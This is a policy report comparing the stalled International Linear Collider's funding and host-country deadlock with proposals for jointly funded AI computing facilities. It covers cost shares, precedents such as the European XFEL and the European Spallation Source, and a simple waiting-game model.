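# Does the stalled International Linear Collider predict how shared AI computing facilities would be funded and located?

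## The stalled collider and the proposed shared AI facilities

The International Linear Collider (ILC) is a proposed particle accelerator, about 20 kilometres long and straight, that would collide electrons and positrons so that physicists could study the Higgs boson. Physicists from Asia, Europe and North America finished its technical design in 2013, but no government has yet agreed to build it. Some researchers and policy analysts now want several states to pay jointly for a computing centre, or a linked group of centres, large enough to train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. This report calls that a shared AI facility. The precedents they cite are mostly projects that succeeded, above all CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The ILC comes from the same branch of science as CERN, and whatever held it up might also hold up a shared AI facility.

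### The machine and its history

The Higgs boson is the particle associated with a field that gives other fundamental particles their mass. Physicists found it in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre ring. The LHC collides protons, which are made of smaller particles, so each collision leaves a mess of debris. Electrons and positrons, their antimatter counterparts, have no known parts. Scientific American's *Japan Delays Decision for Hosting Next Big Particle Collider* calls their collisions "clean" because physicists can easily identify what comes out.

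Electrons would start from one end of the ILC's tunnel and positrons from the other, and the two beams would collide in the middle. Along the way, about 8,000 superconducting cavities, hollow metal chambers kept at two degrees above absolute zero, would accelerate the particles with radio waves. The tunnel is straight because electrons that travel in a ring lose energy at every bend. In a straight tunnel, each particle passes through each cavity only once, so the machine's length largely determines the energy it can reach. The first stage would collide beams at a combined 250 GeV (billion electronvolts).

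*Status of the International Linear Collider* (2025), by the ILC International Development Team and ILC-Japan, gives the most recent cost estimate, which is 6.8 billion US dollars at January 2024 prices for the accelerator and its technical facilities, plus 196 billion yen for civil engineering, with an uncertainty of about 30%. The estimate excludes land, roads and power lines to the site, preparatory engineering and the experiments. The machine would use 111 megawatts when running. Preparation would take four years and construction nine.

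The design was international from the start. Three separate efforts, in Germany, Japan and the United States, merged into one under the International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA), the body through which physicists coordinate their plans for large machines. ICFA set up a Global Design Effort in 2005, and the acknowledgements by Behnke, Brau and colleagues (2013), in *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report*, list funding bodies from 25 countries and the European Commission. What these funders had agreed to was limited. The United States put about $25 million into ILC research in its 2006 budget, and other regions spent roughly similar amounts. According to the National Research Council's *International Progress Toward the ILC* (2006), all the countries had agreed to support continuing research without committing themselves to construction. The main dates since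 then are few:

- August 2004: an expert panel recommends superconducting cavities, which settles the choice between the competing technologies. ICFA adopts the recommendation immediately.
- October 2012: a few months after the Higgs discovery, Japan's association of high-energy physicists proposes that Japan host the machine. Mękała (2026), in *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders*, dates the physicists' first official expression of interest to 2011.
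- June 2013: the technical design report appears, for a machine of 500 GeV.
- 2017: to save money, the project's planners halve the starting energy and shorten the tunnel to about 20 kilometres. *The International Linear Collider Machine Staging Report 2017* (2017) puts the saving at about a third, or 40% if research on cheaper cavities pays off. ICFA endorses the smaller version the same year.
- 2022: an advisory panel to Japan's science ministry concludes that it would be premature to open even a preparatory laboratory.
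- 2026: the ILC remains unapproved. In Mękała's words, Japan's government "has never committed to hosting the project".

"Stalled" is therefore more exact than "cancelled", because engineers are still working on the collider thirteen years after finishing its design, although no decision to build it has been made. About 120 people in Japan, South Korea and Europe have been working on the technology, and Japan supports the research with roughly 660 million yen a year. The science advisory committee of KEK (2026), Japan's accelerator laboratory, reviewed this work in February 2026 and observed that it was mainly about technological readiness and did not address the broader questions of how to realise the project.

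The trouble for the ILC has been too few hosts, a host being the country where a shared facility stands. Since 2012 Japan has been the only country offering a site. Barry Barish, who led the Global Design Effort, told New Atlas that "it's either Japan or it's going to be on the shelf for a while". Countries do sometimes compete for such facilities. Japan bid in 2005 for ITER, the international fusion reactor, and lost to France. In 2006 the National Research Council expected more than one country to bid for the ILC too, but by the time the design was ready, no countries were competing for it. The rivalry over sites was inside Japan, where more than ten candidates in 2003 had become two by 2010.

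Japan's physicists offered to host the International Linear Collider, with support from local officials and many legislators, but the cabinet never made an offer. After a panel called for shelving the idea in 2022, Brian Foster, one of the editors of the design report, told Physics World that attention should turn to finding a host elsewhere (*Panel calls on physicists to shelve notion of Japan hosting the international*). Linear collider physicists proposed a version for CERN in 2024, but the group drafting Europe's new strategy preferred a circular machine (List, Nakada and Stapnes, 2025, *First Reflections on the Recommendations of the European Strategy Group*).

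The two problems need different remedies. When many countries want to host a facility, they need a fair way to choose a host and console the losers. If no country is willing to pay the host's share of the cost, which planners put at about half for the ILC, a better selection procedure will not help, and the terms of hosting have to change.

### What a shared AI facility would consist of

Engineers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), working on the same job. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need a very fast network and sit close together in one building or a small group of buildings. They use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the site needs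 a large grid connection and cooling plant. The largest training sites draw several hundred megawatts or more, a multiple of what the ILC would need. Technicians run the site, while a separate staff of researchers and engineers prepares the data, designs the training runs and tests the models. These researchers are scarce, and private companies compete for them.

Like a big accelerator laboratory, a shared AI facility would need an expensive building, special hardware and a great deal of power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points to two differences. AI computing clusters have not so far needed a workforce like the LHC's, which drew on more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade. An AI facility could also grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did, because GPUs and servers are modular. A data centre can train models with half its chips installed, whereas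 the ILC could not make Higgs bosons in useful numbers until nearly all its cavities were in place. A cautious government could therefore fund an AI facility in instalments. But Chatham House also notes that the chips are in short supply, which money alone may not fix quickly.

The best-known proposal is called "CERN for AI". Its supporters, including the computer scientists Gary Marcus and Holger Hoos, want an international research institution with its own public money and computing resources, so that AI safety does not depend on a handful of private companies. Some want the institution to build safer AI systems, while others would limit it to safety research on models trained by companies, which it would need the companies' permission to examine. An institution of the second kind might need only fairly modest computers, so the history of a multibillion-dollar collider has little relevance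 to it. The comparison is relevant to proposals for a facility that trains frontier models itself. One of these is the "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Under this plan, the United States would lead the project and make the daily decisions, while its partners would have a say in a small number of them.

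None of these ideas is nearly as far along as the ILC was in 2013. Forethought describes most of its series as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and Chatham House concludes that the realistic objectives of a CERN for AI still need research. No AI project has a history that could be compared with the collider's year by year, so the comparison is limited to the position governments would be in once asked to commit.

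### The argument from the collider

Put as an argument, the claim under test runs as follows:

1. The ILC stalled from identifiable causes.
2. Those causes come from features that a shared AI facility would also have.
3. Nothing about AI offsets them.
4. So a shared AI facility should stall too.

Here, a stalling cause is a feature of a project that gives the governments involved a reason to postpone commitment. The definition refers to postponement because Japan has neither accepted the ILC nor finally refused it. The "should" in the conclusion means "is likely to", as in "a bridge of this design should fail in a strong wind". One shared AI facility going ahead would therefore not refute the conclusion, but several would.

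In 2022, the Japanese ministry's panel named its concerns about the ILC: a cost far above that of earlier science projects in Japan, uncertainty over how much foreign governments would contribute, and a lack of broad support among Japanese academics. A separate panel of international experts, convened by the ILC's promoters, attributed the lack of progress to a disagreement between Japan and its potential partners about who should move first. Mękała more vaguely blames an "unclear international situation". These accounts are compatible but emphasize different causes, and the promoters had an interest in an explanation that did not question the collider's merits.

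Governments may also have held back from the ILC mainly because the physics became less exciting, in which case its history would have no bearing on AI, where results are not in short supply. According to an item in Linear Collider Newsline, physicists had at first hoped that the LHC would find other new particles besides the Higgs, which a smaller, straight collider could then study in detail. The LHC found the Higgs but none of the others. Waning excitement can only be part of the explanation, however, because Europe's 2020 strategy still ranked an electron-positron collider for studying the Higgs as the highest priority after the LHC. Scientists still wanted such a collider, though the case for building a straight one had weakened.

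It is less clear that the causes of the ILC's stall would apply to shared AI facilities. Some come from the machine itself, which costs too much for most national science budgets and has to stand in one place. A shared AI facility would also be too expensive for most of those budgets, and it would need a single site to the extent that its chips must sit close together. Other causes come from conditions in Japan. When the government expressed interest in March 2019 without committing, Scientific American reported a public debt of nearly $11 trillion, about twice the country's annual output, and a fear among scientists in other fields that the ILC would reduce their funding. Some politicians proposed paying for it from outside the science budget for this reason. A country with healthier finances might worry less about the cost, and one that treated AI as industrial or defence policy might never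 consult its physicists and biologists.

The claim that nothing about AI offsets these causes is the boldest of the four, because a single strong counterweight would defeat it. Computing power can be sold or reserved for those who paid, it has military as well as commercial uses, and a government that waits may fall behind. Governments had no comparable military or commercial reason to fear going without the ILC. But a strong state may prefer to keep such a valuable technology at home, and Chatham House observes that most leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes a new international body arguably harder to found today than in the years after the Second World War. AI may therefore bring obstacles that the ILC never met. Refuting the argument would show only that the ILC is a poor guide to whether a shared AI facility will be built, not that one will be.

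If the argument is right, a stall in shared AI facilities would probably be hard to see at first. Governments paid for twenty years of research on the ILC while each kept the construction decision open, and the project looked healthy throughout, with design reports, workshops and agreements between laboratories. The corresponding signs in AI would be joint studies, declarations of support and networks linking computers that countries already own. Stronger evidence of progress would be a government accepting both a site and its share of the cost.

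### The danger of choosing a case because it failed

The ILC is of interest here because it stalled, but one failure is poor evidence about why projects stall. When only a failure is examined, every feature it has looks like a cause. Suppose the suspected cause is that the host must pay half. If, hypothetically, ten large international facilities had asked their hosts for half and eight had been built, the ILC's host would still have faced a heavy bill, but that bill could hardly explain why the ILC stalled and those eight did not. Testing a suspected cause requires knowing how often projects with the feature stall and how often projects without it do, and neither rate can be learned from the ILC alone.

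The ILC's basic accelerating technology is unlikely to be what kept governments from approving it. The European XFEL, a large research accelerator in Hamburg, runs successfully on the same kind of superconducting cavities that the ILC would use.

Proponents of shared AI facilities make the same mistake in reverse. CERN and Intelsat come to mind as models because they worked. Forethought rightly calls Intelsat a proof of concept that a multilateral project can build a commercially and strategically important technology, but this establishes only that such a success is possible. The ILC establishes just as firmly that a finished design with wide scientific support can go unbuilt for over a decade, and neither case shows how likely either outcome is.

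Each suspected cause therefore needs checking against facilities that governments built and others they abandoned. If the same cause was present in facilities that were built, it is at most part of the explanation, and the next question is what those projects had that the ILC lacked, such as an existing laboratory to build on or a host with its own reasons for wanting the machine. Few facilities of this size exist, and no two had the same politics, so the comparison can rule out some explanations and weaken others, but it can't reliably show how often such projects get built.

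## Why the host country is asked to pay about half

No treaty or government decision has set Japan's share of the collider's cost. Physicists, officials and journalists have for years repeated the expectation that Japan would pay half. When the Japanese government declined to commit in March 2019, Physics World's *Disappointment as Japan fails to commit to hosting the International Linear Collider* reported a price of about $7.5 billion, with Japan expected to pay half and the United States, Canada and Europe the rest. Adolphsen, Barone, Barish and colleagues (2013), in *Accelerator Baseline Design*, a volume of the collider's design report, had recommended only that the host pay a "significantly larger share" than the other members.

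### What the host share counts

The host share is the percentage of construction costs that the host country pays. It does not cover running costs, meaning electricity, staff and repairs. In 2019 KEK asked seven physicists from three continents how governments might divide the costs. Their report, KEK's *Recommendations on ILC Project Implementation* (2019), proposed that all members share the running costs and agree on a formula before construction begins. In most large projects, each country pays running costs roughly in proportion to what it paid for construction, according to Foster, Barish and colleagues in *Governance of the International Linear Collider Project* (2010). Under that formula, a host that paid for half the collider's construction would also pay about half its electricity bill for twenty years. Physicists never settled how to divide the running costs. Brian Foster, who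 led a later review of the same questions, wrote in Newsline's *Addressing the known unknowns* (2015) that views around the world were strongly held and "mutually incompatible".

The host's share is also based on the value of what it contributes rather than the cash it spends. Members of a project like the ILC make much of their contribution in kind, as finished components or staff instead of money. Under the rules that KEK's group proposed, the project would credit each component at the price estimated when the governments sign, whatever the contributing country later spends on it. That country would also stay responsible for the component's performance and upkeep for the life of the project. The host's tunnels would count as an in-kind contribution too, so if the rock turned out worse than expected, the host would pay more but its official share would stay the same.

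A host country that agreed to pay half would end up paying rather more, because its share doesn't include local infrastructure and services. The group expected the host to buy the land, build the regional transport links, and offer foreign staff affordable housing, schools, medical care and help finding work for their families. *Addendum ILC Global Project* adds groundwater handling and power transmission to the uncounted costs. The host would also start paying early. *Proposal for the ILC Preparatory Laboratory (Pre-lab)* (2021) assigns it the geological surveys and the detailed design of the tunnels, at about 65 million dollars, before construction can start. That is under 1% of the total, but the host would have spent it for nothing if the project then fell through.

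### The reasons for a large share

The simplest reason is that tunnels have to be dug on site, whereas partner countries can make superconducting cavities at home and ship them. KEK's group added that the host should provide the tunnels and buildings because it will own them when the experiments end. The group said the host should also provide "a significant part" of the conventional facilities, such as power distribution, cooling water and ventilation, because these depend on local regulations and utility companies. Partners might send transformers or pumps.

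Money spent on the site also tends to stay in the host country. Local firms win the tunnelling contracts, local workers do much of the installation, and a permanent laboratory brings in scientists who rent houses and pay taxes. The collider's backers emphasized these benefits in Japan. The proposed site is in the Tōhoku region, and they presented the project as part of the region's recovery from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

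The partners want their money spent at home too, and in-kind contributions allow it. Adolphsen and colleagues called this important "for political reasons". The practice is general. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), based on surveys of facility managers and funders, recommends that each partner state at the outset what it expects, including industrial return and job creation. If every country pays mostly in goods from its own factories, the host's larger share goes largely to its own companies. That share weighs heavily on the host's science budget but much less on its national economy. Japan's other scientists share the science budget, so the benefit to the economy would not have reassured them.

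Japan's own reviewers were not convinced that the local benefits were worth a premium. According to *Physicists await Japanese government decision on the International Linear Collider* (Banks, 2019), the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reported in December 2018 that the collider's importance beyond research was "unclear" and "considered to be limited". If the council was right, Japan still had a reason to pay for the tunnels, but little reason to pay a large share of the rest.

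Nobody seems to have derived the half from these reasons, but a simple calculation comes close to it. *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 3* (2007) separated 1.83 billion dollars of site-specific work from 4.79 billion of parts that any country could supply. Planners then thought in terms of three equal regions, the Americas, Asia and Europe. A host that paid for all the site work and a third of the rest would have paid 52% of the total. By 2013 planners had dropped the three-way split, but the expectation that the host would pay about half remained.

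### Half of the 2024 estimate

The 2024 estimate puts the civil engineering at 196 billion yen. It leaves this amount in yen because the ILC International Development Team and ILC-Japan assume that Japan would pay for it. The team converts Japanese machinery prices at 129.6 yen to the dollar, a rate based on purchasing power rather than the foreign exchange market. At that rate, the civil engineering would add about 1.5 billion dollars to the 6.8 billion dollars for the rest of the machine.

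| Part of the machine | Cost (billion dollars) | Share of total | Who would provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting cavities and their power supply | 3.69 | 45% | All members, mostly in kind |
| Other accelerator components | 1.71 | 21% | All members, mostly in kind |
| Conventional facilities | 1.38 | 17% | Largely the host |
| Civil engineering | 1.51 | 18% | The host |
| Total | 8.29 | | |

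Half of the total is about 4.1 billion dollars. Civil engineering would take 1.5 billion of that, and the remaining 2.6 billion would pay for about 39% of everything else. If Japan also provided all the conventional facilities, it would have supplied everything tied to the site, which comes to 35% of the total, and would still owe about 1.25 billion dollars' worth of accelerator parts. Japan would pay that last 15% of the total because it is the host, since those parts are not tied to the site.

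The result does not depend much on the exchange rate. A rate meant for machinery converts the price of tunnels only roughly, and *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) lists two converted values for the same civil works, one about three-quarters higher than the other. But even if the tunnels cost 2 billion dollars, half of the total would rise only to 4.4 billion, and Japan's share of the costs other than tunnels would be 35% instead of 39%.

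The 30% uncertainty in the estimate matters more, because half could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.4 billion dollars. For an earlier version of the estimate, raising the chance of staying within budget from 50% to 85% would have required setting aside another 25%, according to *The International Linear Collider. A Global Project* (2019). Besides the land, the experiments and the other exclusions, the total leaves out staff time, which the team puts at about 7,500 working years for laboratory staff and 2,650 for installation. KEK's group also wanted a central reserve for unforeseen costs, provisionally 10% of the project.

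Between 2017 and 2024, the estimated cost of the ILC's accelerator and conventional facilities rose by about 60%. The ILC International Development Team and ILC-Japan attribute about 35 percentage points of this to worldwide inflation. The rest comes from smaller changes, including new assumptions about mass production, shifts in exchange rates, design updates, and a switch from the lowest supplier bid, used in the 2013 estimate, to the average of supplier quotations. Civil engineering costs rose by about 50%, with about 30 points due to higher construction prices in Japan and the rest to more detailed design work. An international committee reviewed the figures and found them reasonable.

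Inflation raises tax revenue as well as prices, so the part of the increase that made the collider harder to afford is probably closer to 20 or 25 points than to 60. A finance ministry may not have seen it that way. CERN Courier's *International committee backs 250 GeV ILC* (2018) reported that the smaller 2017 design was meant to cut up to 40% from a price of 7.8 billion dollars. Seven years after the redesign, the smaller machine cost more in current dollars than the larger one had in 2012 dollars.

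### Two facilities approved on similar terms

The European XFEL and the European Spallation Source both went ahead with host shares near half, so a share of that size is not enough by itself to stop a project. The XFEL, near Hamburg, is a 3.4-kilometre X-ray laser that scientists use to study molecules and materials. According to European XFEL's *Facts and Figures*, it cost 1.22 billion euros at 2005 prices, of which Germany paid 58%, Russia 27%, and each of the other partners between 1% and 3%.

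Germany's share of the European XFEL changed considerably before it settled at about half. When the partners launched a reduced version of the laser in 2007, DESY (2007), the Hamburg laboratory behind the project, announced that Germany would pay at most 75%. DESY's *Contracts awarded for European XFEL civil engineering works* put the limit at 60% the following year, when some partners were still negotiating their contributions. The founding agreement of 2009 set Germany's share at 54% (DESY's *The European XFEL GmbH*). The project later ran 150 million euros short. Russia pledged 50 million, and a German ministry official told Physics World that Germany was likely to provide most of the remainder.

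So Germany's share at Hamburg depended partly on how much its partners left unpaid. It fell as they joined and rose again when the money ran out. A large host share may therefore be a sign of weak support from partners as well as a burden that discourages hosts, and its size alone does not distinguish the two. Germany was willing to begin without knowing the final figure, but Japan never was.

Sweden and Denmark jointly host the European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, which will fire protons at a metal target to release neutrons for studying the structure of materials. According to ESS, the two countries cover 47.5% of its construction budget of 1.84 billion euros, or about 875 million euros. Prospective partners hesitated for several years before the funding came together. Construction began in 2014, and ESS (2022) expected to finish in 2028. In 2022, the members agreed to find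 another 550 million euros after delays during the pandemic, as Research Professional News reported in *Member countries agree to cover cost hike after Covid-19 pandemic delays construction*. Despite these problems, governments approved and funded ESS, which they have never done for the ILC.

Sweden and Denmark also got an unusual deal on running costs. Slides by ESS's management show the hosts paying 47.5% of construction, nearly all in cash, but only 15% of operations. The other members pay for 52.5% of construction, about 70% of it in kind, and 85% of operations. An ESS fact sheet puts the running costs at about 140 million euros a year. Over twenty years, the hosts would therefore pay about 1.3 billion of the 4.6 billion euros for construction and operations, or 28%. If Japan's government had expected similar terms, paying half of the ILC's construction cost would have meant paying much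 less than half of the total. Under the proportional formula that Foster and colleagues found to be common, Japan would also have paid half of the running costs.

Two cases can show that a project can be approved with a host share near half, but they cannot show that such a share does no harm. Both facilities were also much cheaper than the ILC. Germany paid about 0.7 billion euros and the hosts of the ESS about 0.9 billion, while Japan would have paid more than 4 billion dollars. Relative to the host's economy, however, the amounts are similar. The Swedish and Danish contribution came to a little over 0.1% of the two countries' combined annual output, and half of the ILC would be about 0.1% of Japan's. The ITER fusion reactor costs far more than any of these machines, and the European Union still agreed to pay about 45% of it. Japan's 2022 panel compared the ILC's cost with that of earlier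 Japanese science projects rather than with the economy, and on that measure it was exceptional. The OECD's surveys suggest that science budgets elsewhere are also tight, since many funders reported that they were close to the limit of what they could spend on very large facilities. The host's half made the ILC hard to approve, but not impossible.

### How far the reasons carry over to an AI facility

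The first reason, that hosts should pay for whatever can't be moved, applies almost unchanged to shared AI facilities. In a new AI data centre, the chips, servers and network usually account for around two-thirds of the cost, and the building, electrical plant and cooling account for the rest. The proportions vary with chip prices and with how much new power supply the site needs. A third is close to the 35% of the ILC's cost that is tied to its site, so by that reasoning the host of a shared AI facility should pay about as large a fraction as Japan would have.

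The ILC's planners wanted firms in three regions of the world to make the cavities, so that each partner could contribute products from its own industry. Most governments could not do this with AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A country such as Canada or France would mostly have to contribute cash, which would go abroad.

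In round numbers for illustration, a shared AI facility might cost 10 billion dollars, with 6.7 billion for computing equipment and 3.3 billion for the site. A host that paid half would cover the whole site and 1.7 billion of the equipment. Japan's extra 1.25 billion for the ILC would have bought accelerator parts that Japanese companies could make, but the AI host's 1.7 billion would go to foreign chip suppliers. Some of the 3.3 billion would also go abroad, because large transformers and cooling machinery are often imported. Spending at home would therefore justify a host share of about a third at most.

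A host that makes the chips is the exception. If the United States hosted the facility, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, much of its own contribution and much of its partners' money would go to American firms. That would make the usual argument for a large host share stronger than it ever was for a collider. The partners would get almost none of the industrial return that persuades governments to join laboratories, so they would want something else for their money, most obviously computing time.

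Chips also lose value much faster than accelerators. A collider's magnets and cavities work for decades, while large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year. Old chips still run, but a facility for training frontier models has to keep buying new ones. Suppose the 10-billion-dollar facility replaces its equipment every five years at the same price. Over twenty years it would buy four sets, bringing its total capital cost to 30 billion dollars, of which the site accounts for 11%.

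Governments would then have to decide whether replacement chips count as construction or as running costs, and that decision would matter more to the host than the headline percentage. If the members shared the cost of replacements on the same terms as the original construction, a host with a half share would pay 15 billion dollars over the twenty years. On the terms that Sweden and Denmark obtained, 47.5% of construction and 15% of later costs, the host would pay about 7.8 billion. Governments could truthfully describe the host share as "about half" under either agreement. The example understates the host's costs because it leaves out electricity and staff. It also assumes that each new set of chips costs no more than the last, but frontier training runs have been growing, so later sets would probably cost more.

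One of KEK's arguments is stronger for a shared AI facility. Few people would want to buy a disused collider tunnel, but a building with a large grid connection and working cooling plant is worth a great deal to any cloud company. When the AI facility closed, the host would own a building that had kept its value, while the partners would have paid largely for chips that had lost theirs. The partners could therefore reasonably ask the host to pay more, even though the host's firms had earned less from the construction.

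Jobs, however, give a country less reason to pay a large share for an AI facility than for an accelerator. Building a large data centre can occupy thousands of workers for a few years, but the permanent staff is typically between several dozen and a few hundred. The European XFEL, which cost roughly a tenth as much as our example, has more than 450 employees, and another 240 or so people from DESY run its accelerator. The ESS had 499 employees when it was little more than half built. Accelerator laboratories also attract visiting scientists who come to run experiments, whereas the users of an AI facility can log in from anywhere. A host could insist that the members put a research institute next to the machines, which would bring in the scarce and well-paid people who design the training runs. That would be a separate bargain, because the computers do not need the researchers nearby.

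The prestige of hosting one of the world's few frontier training sites is harder to weigh. It would surely have some value, but residents may mostly notice the demand for electricity and water. Since the contracts and payroll would not cover the government's half of the cost, it would have to justify the expense mainly by the value of the facility's computing power to the country.

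## Why neither Japan nor its partners would commit first

Other countries expected Japan to pay half of the collider's cost, but nobody had negotiated that share. Reaching an agreement required one government to start negotiations by offering a site or money. From 2013 to 2026 no government did, although several indicated they would respond if another went first.

### The political record from 2013 to 2022

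In May 2013 Japan's science ministry (MEXT) asked the Science Council of Japan to examine the proposal to host the ILC. The council replied on 30 September, according to Newsline's *ILC moves forward in Japan* (2013). The council's *Report on the International Linear Collider Project* accepted the scientific case for an electron-positron collider but found it too early to approve construction in Japan. It advised the government to study the open questions for two to three years, and to talk with funding authorities abroad until it clearly understood how countries would divide the cost, before deciding whether to host.

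CERN's council updated the European strategy for particle physics the same year. Milstead's *e+e- colliders* quotes the passage in which Europe "looks forward to a proposal from Japan to discuss a possible participation". So by the end of 2013, Japan's scientific advisers wanted to know what Europe would pay before Japan offered a site, but Europe wanted that offer before discussing payment.

MEXT set up an advisory panel in 2014 that spent four years studying the collider's costs and scientific value. The ministry then consulted the Science Council of Japan again, about the smaller 250 GeV machine. In December 2018 a council committee reported in its *Assessment of the Revised Plan of International Linear Collider Project* that it was "not yet convinced" that the likely results justified Japan's large share of the cost. It also saw no clear prospect of proper cost-sharing, and it urged the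 government to be cautious about announcing any commitment. A bigger foreign contribution would have eased both worries by reducing Japan's share.

KEK's *MEXT explains its view on the ILC to ICFA* (2019) reproduces the statement in which the ministry gave its own view when ICFA met in Tokyo in March 2019. The ministry had "not yet reached declaration" for hosting the ILC, wanted Japan's scientists to settle whether they supported the project, and would follow the next update of the European strategy. Meanwhile, it would keep discussing the ILC with other governments "while having an interest" in it. KEK called this the first time Japan's government had shown its interest directly to the world's scientists. Physics World reported that ICFA's chair, Geoffrey Taylor, was encouraged but told reporters that physicists were now waiting for the government to "commit and declare its interest in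 becoming the host".

Neither side's position changed much over the next two years. In January 2020 the Science Council left the ILC off its list of large projects to start immediately, where the ministry had said the project had to show it had support. In June, CERN's council said European physicists would want to collaborate if Japan built the collider in good time. ICFA then created the International Development Team to plan a preparatory laboratory, which would finish the engineering design while governments negotiated. The team estimated that the laboratory would cost about 23 billion yen and asked Japan to express an interest in hosting the collider before the laboratory opened.

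The science minister, Kōichi Hagiuda, replied in parliament in February 2021 that before considering a budget for the laboratory, Japan needed a clear view of what the United States and Europe would contribute to the collider itself. Within weeks, according to slides by KEK (2021), ICFA had decided to tell the Japanese government that it looked forward to the minister inviting foreign officials to a discussion.

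MEXT reconvened its advisory panel that July and asked the other governments where they stood. Its *Summary of Discussions on Issues Relating to the International Linear Collider Project* (2022) reports their answers. Because of its finances, France was not considering any funding. Germany and Britain said they could hardly discuss the ILC until Japan declared itself the host. The United States supported a Japanese initiative on the assumption that Japan would host the collider, and would decide its own contribution during the preparatory phase. None of the four wanted the collider on its own territory, and none was known to have budgeted for the preparatory laboratory.

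The panel's members disagreed about what Japan should do with these answers. One argued that there would be no progress unless Japan took the lead. Another thought Japan would struggle to decide unless Europe and the United States agreed to bear an appropriate share. In February 2022 the panel concluded that it was premature to open the laboratory, and it recommended separating the question of which country would host the machine from the technical work for now. It thought physicists had raised the question of the host too early, before governments agreed that they wanted the machine, which had made the cost harder to discuss.

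### The expert panel's diagnosis

The International Development Team then convened an International Expert Panel to find out why political progress had stalled. Tatsuya Nakada, the physicist who chaired the team's executive board, also chaired the panel. The ILC International Development Team's *International Expert Panel* page lists twelve other members, of whom only Katsuo Tokushuku represented Japan. He had also sat on the ministry's advisory panel.

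The experts found that the governments disagreed about which step should come first. According to a summary by the ILC International Development Team and ILC-Japan, the likely partners thought that Japan should first express an interest in hosting, and that governments would then negotiate who joined and on what terms. MEXT expected an international agreement to build the collider, not tied to any site, before anyone discussed the host. Newsline's *Decision to host* (2023) called this disagreement a "chicken or egg story". The experts blamed the deadlock on a lack of talks between government authorities. Members of Japan's parliament had been holding political discussions with the United States since 2013 and with France and Germany since 2018, but legislators could not commit their ministries.

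Each side had sensible reasons for wanting the other to commit first. An official in London or Berlin who asks a finance ministry for several hundred million euros has to explain what the money will build, where and when. Without a host country, the official cannot say where and can only guess when. The ILC International Development Team's *Recommendation for the ICFA ILC effort* (2022) gives Japan's reasons. The Japanese ministry believed that expressing an interest would weaken its negotiating position. It also feared that once the preparatory laboratory existed, Japan would find it very hard not to build the collider, even if foreign governments offered too little.

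The physicist Hitoshi Murayama made a similar point to Physics World, saying that the ministry did not want to fund a laboratory that some of the project's supporters might read as tacit approval of the whole collider. Making the first step smaller did not help because the ministry's main concern was that others would see the laboratory as a promise. Japan also lacked the reassurance of experience because it had never hosted a large international research facility, as Nakada told CERN Courier in *Reports evaluate case for the ILC in Japan* (2022).

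The ministry's preferred order was less neutral than it looked. Since none of the four governments wanted to host, Japan would have been the obvious site even under an agreement "not tied to a site". Leaving the site out would mainly have changed who committed first. It would also have left the partners unable to say how much they were committing, because the host pays far more than anyone else. A linear collider was not CERN's top priority, which weakens the ministry's possible reply that one might be built there and that a real choice of sites would strengthen Japan's negotiating position.

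The collider's supporters said that each side was waiting for the other to commit. That doesn't explain France's decision, since France cited its finances as the reason for not paying and did not ask Japan to move first. Banks asked whether the Science Council's 2018 report was "a Japanese way of saying no". Asking for foreign money that is unlikely to come can be a polite refusal, but it can also be sincere, since a government that expects to pay 4 billion dollars has good reason to ask who will pay the rest. Nobody made the large, firm foreign pledge that would have shown which it was, by forcing a ministry that only wanted an excuse to find a new one.

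In March 2022 the International Development Team advised ICFA to continue its effort only if Japan raised its research budget and the preparatory laboratory had new prospects. It suggested that KEK begin the Japanese process for setting up the laboratory by the end of 2023. Japan raised the research budget but did not set up the laboratory, which the team in 2025 still placed after an international agreement. The ministry funds work on cavities, positron sources and beam focusing under the title "Development of key element technologies to improve the performance of future accelerators". The title names neither the ILC nor Japan as a site, as Murayama had expected the ministry to require.

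Japan's physicists have since adopted the ministry's sequence. In their plan, described in *Status of the IDT* (Nakada, 2025), governments first agree that the collider is worth building and how they would choose a site and share the cost. They then settle its design and location, and only after that consider the preparatory laboratory. Someone still has to go first by convening the initial meeting. Nakada thought Europe unlikely to do it while CERN was occupied with its own next machine, and asked whether Japan could take the initiative.

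Little had changed by 2026. The *Midterm Status Report of the ILC Technology Network Activities* (2026) reports that American laboratories wanted to join the technical work, but uncertain funding held them back. The Japanese programme ends in fiscal year 2027. *ITN (ILC technology Network) activity at KEK* (Sakai, 2026) describes a plan for two further years to test the programme's main product, a complete cooled module of cavities.

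### The waiting game in numbers

This deadlock could last even if both sides wanted the collider. For example, in a simple model with invented numbers, Japan is one side and all its partners together are the other. The project costs 8 and is worth 5 to each side, so its total value of 10 exceeds its cost.

If both sides pledge at once, each pays 4 and gains 1. If one side declares alone, the other cuts its offer from 4 to 3, knowing that the first would be embarrassed to withdraw. The first side then pays the remaining 5 and gains nothing, while the other gains 2. If both wait, nobody builds the collider and neither side gains anything.

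A side that expects the other to declare gets 2 by waiting and 1 by declaring. A side that expects the other to wait gets 0 either way, so waiting is never the worse choice. Any drawback to declaring, such as having to defend the decision at home or being unable to back out if the partners offer too little, makes waiting better in the second case too. The table includes this drawback as a loss of 0.5 for a side that declares alone, and then adds a loss of 1 for each side if both wait.

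| Outcome (Japan's gain, partners' gain) | Basic game | Declaring alone costs 0.5 | Delay also costs each side 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledge | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Japan declares, partners wait | 0, 2 | −0.5, 2 | −0.5, 2 |
| Partners declare, Japan waits | 2, 0 | 2, −0.5 | 2, −0.5 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

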